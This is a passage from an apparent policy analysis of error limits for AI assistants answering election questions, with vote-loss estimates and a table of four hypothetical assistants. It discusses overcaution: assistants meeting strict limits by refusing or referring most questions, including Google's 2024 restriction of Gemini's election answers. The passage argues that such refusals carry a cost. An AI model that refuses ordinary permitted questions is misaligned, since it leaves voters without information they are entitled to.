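Another objection is that the harm estimate is too uncertain to support any limit. Leaving e aside, the other factors imply, with 90 percent confidence, that each percentage point of misleading answers leads to between about 1,150 and 21,000 lost votes. A budget of 100 votes could therefore mean a limit anywhere from 0.09 percent down to 0.005 percent.

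For a budget that small, an assistant with a 5 percent error rate fails at either end of the range, so the uncertainty does not change the result. For a budget of 5,000 votes, the limit could be anywhere from 0.24 to 4.3 percent, so an assistant with a 2 percent error rate might pass or fail. A regulator could use the strict end for registration deadlines and eligibility, where errors do the most harm, and revise the limit as better data arrive. The answer-or-refer rule avoids part of the problem because it needs only the ratio of g to f, not the number of people who ask. A company that releases an assistant without setting a limit has still accepted its current error rate.

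The most practical objection to a strict limit is that it encourages refusals, because an assistant can reach an error rate of zero by never answering. Google came close to this in 2024, when it described in a post restricting Gemini's responses to election questions and applying similar restrictions to its AI search summaries. These restrictions were easier to defend then, when testers judged about half of assistants' answers inaccurate.

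A test can account for votes lost to refusals by scoring each referral as a loss of g votes and each misleading answer as a loss of f votes. The table compares four hypothetical assistants, with f set to 0.06 and two possible values of g.

| Questions referred without an answer | Misleading share of direct answers | Votes lost per 1,000 questions if g is 0.006 | Votes lost per 1,000 questions if g is 0.001 |
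|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 20% | 1% | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| 60% | 0.1% | 3.6 | 0.6 |
| All | – | 6.0 | 1.0 |

If g is 0.006, the assistant that refers 60 percent of questions causes more lost votes than the one that answers every question and gets 5 percent wrong, even though only the first meets a 0.1 percent error limit. If g is 0.001, the assistant that refers 60 percent of questions causes the fewest lost votes of the four. A regulator who sets a strict error limit without measuring g could therefore increase the number of lost votes.
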